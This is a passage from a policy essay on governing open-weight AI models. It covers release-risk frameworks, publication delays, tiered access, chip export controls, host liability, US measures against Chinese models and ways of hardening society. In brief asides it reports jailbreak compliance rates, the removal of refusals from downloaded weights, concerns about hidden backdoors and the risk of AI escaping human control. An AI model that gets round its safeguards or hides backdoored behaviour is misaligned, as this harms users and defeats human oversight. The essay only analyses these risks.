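The developer chooses a zone by considering four things: where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model becomes too dangerous to publish when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society could withstand. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year but acceptable in three years, once hospitals and power companies have improved their defences. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after a major change, such as giving the model new tools.

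The framework gives weight to the irreversibility of a release, but it has no formula for combining the four considerations and relies on developers' "holistic judgment". Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer with a large investment to recover has a reason to choose green. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, others have to limit the damage.

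Judging how much harm society can withstand is also hard, because published weights reach every society at once. A rich country's banks might cope with a model that would overwhelm a poor country's hospitals. A cautious developer would have to consider the weakest defences, and might therefore never publish a strong model.

Tse and colleagues leave the danger of an AI system escaping human control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

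If only one developer follows the framework, the benefit depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose Z.ai puts a model in the red zone, and Moonshot publishes an equally capable one three months later. Z.ai's restraint gives defenders three months, which might be enough to repair some software but would make little difference to vaccines. If Z.ai had been behind Moonshot, its restraint would have achieved almost nothing.

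### Delays and tiers

A government could require a fixed delay between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights, to give defenders time to prepare. Brooks mentions researchers who want such a delay enforced.

Suppose the United States sets the delay at six months, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally good model after four. The last two months of the delay then protect hardly anyone, and American companies may spend them building products on the Chinese model. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, a long American delay could easily fail this way.

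A fixed delay also treats every danger alike. Six months is longer than necessary for a model whose main new skill is translation, and far too short for one that helps people make viruses. A government could instead end the delay when defenders are ready, perhaps once most users have installed the important updates. The delay would then fit the danger better, but developers couldn't plan around an unknown release date.

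Toh and Jain would divide access by ability permanently, with three tiers.

| Tier | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Mostly registered researchers, developers and businesses, with stricter checks for stronger models | Open or limited, depending on the model |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need, whose use the operator records | Not available for download |

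Regulators or an independent body, not developers, would run the tier system. They would judge each model by its ability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its intended use and safety record. A model's worst result on any measure would decide its tier, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

The tiers would let schools and small businesses keep using open models, while putting the strongest models under something like trusted access. But the top tier might grow very large, because Toh and Jain would move a model towards it if the model works for long periods with authority to act for a user, even when its other abilities would put it lower. Programming agents already work this way, and companies use open models to build them.

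Toh and Jain hope that an international standards body could define the tiers, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical rules. This would be difficult because a country that ignores the tiers can attract developers and customers from countries that follow them. Companies have a good reason to follow the internet's rules, since they can't connect to everyone else otherwise.

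### Controlling chips and hosts

Weights are easy to copy, but the advanced chips that train and run large models are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls can slow the training of the next dangerous model and make it harder to run today's models at scale. They do little to stop a criminal from running a small model on a home computer.

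The United States can do more by itself with chip controls than with most other rules, because its companies design the leading chips. But buyers abroad can still get around them. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

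American policy has also been mixed. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped. House leaders of both parties support adding stricter limits to the annual defence bill. Another proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them.

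Governments can also impose duties on the companies that host models or distribute weights. A cloud host might have to identify its customers and watch for attacks, and a platform such as Hugging Face might have to take down models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Tse and colleagues consider platforms and other intermediaries the main place left for such checks once the developer has lost control. These duties would cover many users of models as large as Kimi K3.

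Such duties fail for small models and for customers who move to a host abroad. A stricter American platform might only lose visitors to ModelScope, a Chinese platform that also distributes open models. Conditions on use also tend to disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again. It isn't settled who is responsible when a modified model causes harm, and a law that held every host responsible would push hosts towards the same cautious filters that caused trouble for Hugging Face's own security team. A sensible law would therefore leave defenders free to run models on their own machines.

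Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Hardly any host could honestly guarantee any model's security, so the rule would probably have worked as a ban.

A ban on open-weight models would be difficult to enforce. In *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a start-up that has improved one, or a modified version hosted in Europe. Inspectors would have to search private computers to find many of the copies. American start-ups would also lose tools that their foreign competitors could keep using. In a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.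 On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Washington's answer to Chinese models

So far, American policy has mostly kept Chinese models out of the government rather than banning them nationwide. In October the administration made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

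The Republican chairmen of two House committees want to go further. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes several of the 12 recommendations in their November report. The government would ban Chinese models from all its systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop spending cybersecurity grants on them. These bans would still let Airbnb use Alibaba's models for customer support. They would make it harder for a foreign government to exploit a hidden flaw in an important system, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model to attack it.

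The chairmen also propose a "national American open-weight initiative", according to Mint. It would give developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) thinks the United States should build its own open models instead of only obstructing China's. He finds the report vague about the specific dangers of Chinese models. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss hidden problems, but this is true of any AI system.

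The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which has passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is milder. It would promote American open models and publicize the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department would have to compare the two groups' adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. Public comparisons could still help companies choose models if the department published its methods and reported the weaknesses of American models too.

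None of these proposals would make an American company publish a strong model. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes an incentive in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. It notes that leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which can punish competitors for working together, because they say they need to cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The institute would grant a "safe harbor" for this cooperation only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

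American companies have published open models irregularly, so a start-up can't plan a product around the next one. Chinese developers release more often and usually under more generous licences. Among models with over 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases come with one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

The institute also argues that American models would be safer for their users. When CAISI used common jailbreaks to make malicious requests in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state planted a backdoor.

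These results matter to a company that wants a reliable product, but much less for misuse, because an attacker who downloads an American model can remove its refusals too. The new models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their makers' trade secrets. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. An American model that hacks no better than Kimi K3 would add little danger, but one that hacks much better would help attackers as well as customers. If the evaluators rejected it, the company would miss its schedule and customers would be left with the models they already had.

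The safe harbor would also let companies that are already very powerful coordinate. Congress would have to define carefully what they may discuss, so that an agreement to stop distillation didn't become an agreement on prices or on which customers to refuse.

The United States could adopt this plan alone, since its main purpose is to give customers an alternative to Chinese models, not to remove them. If Chinese developers responded by publishing stronger models, and American companies then had to beat those, the plan could speed up the series of small increases in risk that worries Tse and colleagues.

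### Might China limit its own releases?

Most of these problems would be easier to solve if China also restricted dangerous open models. There are a few signs that it might. Z.ai cited the danger of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in stages, and it helped write a framework under which developers should suspend some releases entirely. Tse and colleagues report that China's national committee for cybersecurity standards wants stronger safety measures for open-source AI. The committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks, and specify prohibited uses.

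These are signs of caution, not of a general retreat. A list of prohibited uses doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model, and Z.ai eventually published GLM-5.3's weights. The Chinese government also has reasons to keep its developers publishing. The House committees believe it deliberately uses cheap, widely available models to make other countries dependent on China, and Global Times still presents openness as China's policy.

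A Chinese limit on releases would help in the same way as an American one and have the same weakness if other countries ignored it. The two countries could achieve much more together, because they make most of the strongest open models. An agreement to test whether models can help people make biological weapons seems the most realistic, since neither government could keep a pandemic out. They would still need a way to check each other's tests without revealing the dangerous results, and developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, would eventually have to join.

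### Making society harder to attack

A country that can't stop dangerous models from spreading can still make attacks less likely to succeed by helping hospitals install security updates, teaching people to recognise fraud, and requiring DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences. Trump's June order includes some similar measures. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing security holes, and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

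These measures work whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed model, stolen weights or no AI at all. They also leave honest users free to choose their own tools. But they are slow and expensive, and someone has to keep paying for them after public attention has moved on. They help little against harms such as fake sexual images, which a stranger can make without breaking into anything.

A country gains a lot from most of these defences even if it acts alone, because an updated hospital computer resists attackers wherever they are. Biology is the main exception. If one country makes its suppliers screen DNA orders, an attacker can still order from a supplier in another country, and the resulting virus can spread to both.
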